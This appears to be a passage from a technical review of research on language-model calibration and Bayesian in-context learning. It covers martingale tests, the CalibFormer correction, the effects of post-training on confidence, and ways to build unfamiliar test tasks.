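They also checked whether the spread between continuations shrinks at the right rate as the prompt gets longer. GPT-3.5's spread was too small when the prompt contained few values. This is their most worrying result for few-shot learning, though it comes from one old model and one kind of data.

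Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the same idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly in a single text, so each answer became part of the context for the next. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, and a model that settled on a wrong answer would look just as stable.

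#### How much the violations matter

A Bayesian learner should also ignore the order of its examples if the order carries no information. Language models don't, and *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* calls this a clear violation of the assumption behind Bayesian accounts. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that even a model that ignores the order of its context can fail the martingale test, in which case its continuations don't measure knowledge uncertainty correctly.

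Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, but ask how much the difference raises the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Suppose the ideal probability of an outcome is 0.7, and the model gives 0.9 with the examples in one order and 0.5 in the other. Choosing an order at random raises the average NLL by 0.12 above the ideal. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.7, which eliminates the increase in this example.

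One test compared Qwen2.5's predictions with the known Bayesian answer on artificial series, after mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the model's predictions. The excess loss was small. With 256 symbols in the prompt, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7B model when the series had two possible symbols and 0.039 bits when it had four (one bit is 0.69 in the NLL units used elsewhere). For the 14B model, the corresponding figures were 0.011 and 0.022 bits.

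But 256 examples are far more than a few-shot learner gets. In a harder test, the prompt contained pairs of linearly related numbers, and the 7B model had to predict the first digit of the next number. Its excess was 0.39 bits with 25 pairs and 0.13 bits with 100. So the Bayesian description fits worse with fewer examples, at least on this task. As with PFNs, even a perfect fit would guarantee nothing about tasks unlike those in training.

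### More examples, better calibration?

Dhar and colleagues measured calibration on eight classification tasks, including detecting toxic comments, answering medical questions and deciding whether to use a software tool. They chose the prompt examples either at random or by similarity to the query.

Accuracy usually rose with more examples, but the expected calibration error (ECE) fell only slightly. Across three small open models, the average ECE was 0.190 with 3 to 10 examples and 0.181 with 5 to 15. The trend was less consistent on individual tasks. On the tool-use task, one model's ECE grew as examples were added, even though its accuracy stayed about the same.

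They also present CalibFormer, a method that uses the examples to correct the model's confidence. As the language model reads the prompt, it predicts each example's label before reaching it. Together with the labels, these predictions give a record of how often the model has been right on this task and how confident it was. A small transformer, trained on three other language models and ten other tasks, uses this record to estimate the probability that the answer to the query is right. The table gives the average ECE before and after the correction.

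| Model | Random examples, before | After | Similar examples, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.072 | 0.183 | 0.061 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.055 | 0.180 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.102 | 0.049 | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four tasks) | 0.122 | 0.045 | 0.102 | 0.040 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the record at all. With random examples, dividing Phi-4-mini's scores by a single constant fitted to the same record already reduced its ECE from 0.257 to 0.091. The correction can also slightly worsen calibration when a model is already well calibrated. On one task with similar examples, it raised Qwen's ECE from 0.043 to 0.063.

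CalibFormer still worked when Dhar and colleagues estimated the label probabilities from 20 sampled answers, so it could in principle help users of closed models. But it needs such an estimate for every example in the prompt, which multiplies the number of answers that must be sampled. Five examples are also too few to measure accuracy precisely, since one more right answer raises the observed accuracy by 20 percentage points.

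### The effect of post-training

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which uses sample answers, human ratings or automatic rewards for correct solutions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less well calibrated after it, even when their accuracy improves.

The two stages reward different behaviour. Suppose answer A is right in 70% of the cases that the model cannot distinguish, and B is right in the other 30%. Training on NLL favours giving A a probability of 70%. If only correct answers are rewarded, a model that always chooses A is rewarded 70% of the time, while one that chooses A with probability 70% is rewarded only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning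 LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss of calibration under one common family of training methods to updates that depend on the reward but not on the model's uncertainty.

Models are not always well calibrated before post-training either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested models on mathematics and found that all of them had an ECE above 0.3 before reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This training made them more overconfident.

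The effect also depends on the kind of post-training. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds on mathematics problems. Models trained on sample solutions gave the best signal for when to stop reasoning early. Models trained with reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence in finished solutions, and using that confidence to combine several answers beat a majority vote by 6.1 percentage points. These results show that confidence can still be useful for ranking a model's answers.

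A model's stated confidence can be used instead of its label probabilities, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes mixed evidence on how well calibrated it is. Work from 2023 found that stated confidence was better calibrated than label probabilities in models trained to follow instructions, but work from 2024 found that it tended to be too high, perhaps because models imitate how people express certainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite evidence that instruction-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

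Few developers publish calibration results for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### A change of question set

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and measured its calibration on three other multiple-choice sets. The experiment does not test in-context learning, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but it shows what happens to the model's confidence when the questions change.

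They also tested EUA-Cal, which builds on their observation that models are better calibrated early in fine-tuning. It saves a copy of the model from when its calibration is best, then continues training with a penalty for moving too far from that copy's predictions and from the class probabilities implied by its internal features. The table compares ECE after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy with ECE after fine-tuning on the same set used for testing.

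| Test questions | Accuracy after ARC-Easy | ECE after ARC-Easy | ECE after same set | EUA-Cal, after ARC-Easy | EUA-Cal, after same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| SciQ (science) | 92.4% | 0.067 | 0.064 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.8% | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.093 | 0.036 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 0.254 | – | 0.125 | – |

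With ordinary fine-tuning, most of the rise in ECE on ARC-Challenge seems to come from harder questions, because training on ARC-Challenge gave almost the same ECE. A tester who compared only ARC-Easy with ARC-Challenge would have attributed the rise to the change of question set. With EUA-Cal, the change does matter, as ECE on ARC-Challenge was 0.093 after training on ARC-Easy but 0.036 after training on ARC-Challenge.

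If the ordinary model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives 99% on ARC-Easy and 98% on CommonsenseQA, although its accuracy was 21 percentage points lower on CommonsenseQA. By the same calculation, EUA-Cal's average confidence fell from 94% to 86% while its accuracy fell by 20 points, so its uncertainty grew by less than half as much as it should have. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier methods of training reasoning models for calibration similarly helped but left the models overconfident when the data changed.

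### Building an unfamiliar task

Any of these question sets may be familiar to the language models. SciQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA date from 2017 to 2019, years before Llama 3, so its original training may have included their questions. The eight tasks in Dhar and colleagues' study were new to CalibFormer, but not necessarily to the language models. Testers who can't inspect a model's training data have to construct tasks that are unlikely to be in it.

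There are several ways to do this, each with a weakness:

- **Invented labels.** The tester replaces "positive" and "negative" with made-up words. The model can't rely on the usual meaning of the labels, but the underlying distinction is still familiar.
- **New rules.** The tester generates a rule at random and labels the examples with it. The exact rule is probably new, though the model may have seen many of the same type.
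- **Data from after training.** The tester uses events or documents that didn't exist when the model was trained. The facts are new, but the kind of question may not be.

Falck and colleagues built a test of the second type. A program creates imaginary patients, half of whom have a symptom. Patients with the symptom have a 70% chance of having a disease, and the others have a 30% chance. The prompt describes 80 patients in words, and the model generates 40 more. As with synthetic functions, the testers know the true probabilities.

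Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the martingale test on these patients. This means their predictions were inconsistent, but the test doesn't measure whether they were too narrow. The task is also only partly unfamiliar, since a model has presumably learned from other text that symptoms go with diseases. A harder version would use made-up words for the symptom and the disease, or make the disease rarer among patients with the symptom.

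With only a few patients, the right answer would be less clear. If the prompt contains five patients with the symptom, four of whom have the disease, a learner that starts out considering every disease rate equally likely should give the next such patient a probability of 5/7, or 71%. A learner whose prior favours rates near 50%, and counts as much as six earlier patients, three of them ill, should give 7/11, or 64%. A language model's prior is unknown, so neither answer is wrong. With 40 such patients, 28 of them ill, the two answers are 69% and 67%, so the prior hardly matters, but a task with that many examples is no longer few-shot.

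A tester can get around this by testing the model on many generated tasks instead of one. For example, the program could draw a new disease rate for each of 1,000 tasks, show the model five patients from each and ask about a sixth. The tester knows how the rates were drawn, so they can calculate the ideal predictor's average NLL. They can also measure the model's calibration over all the tasks without knowing the model's prior. Repeating the test with made-up words, and then with a reversed rule, would show whether the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does.
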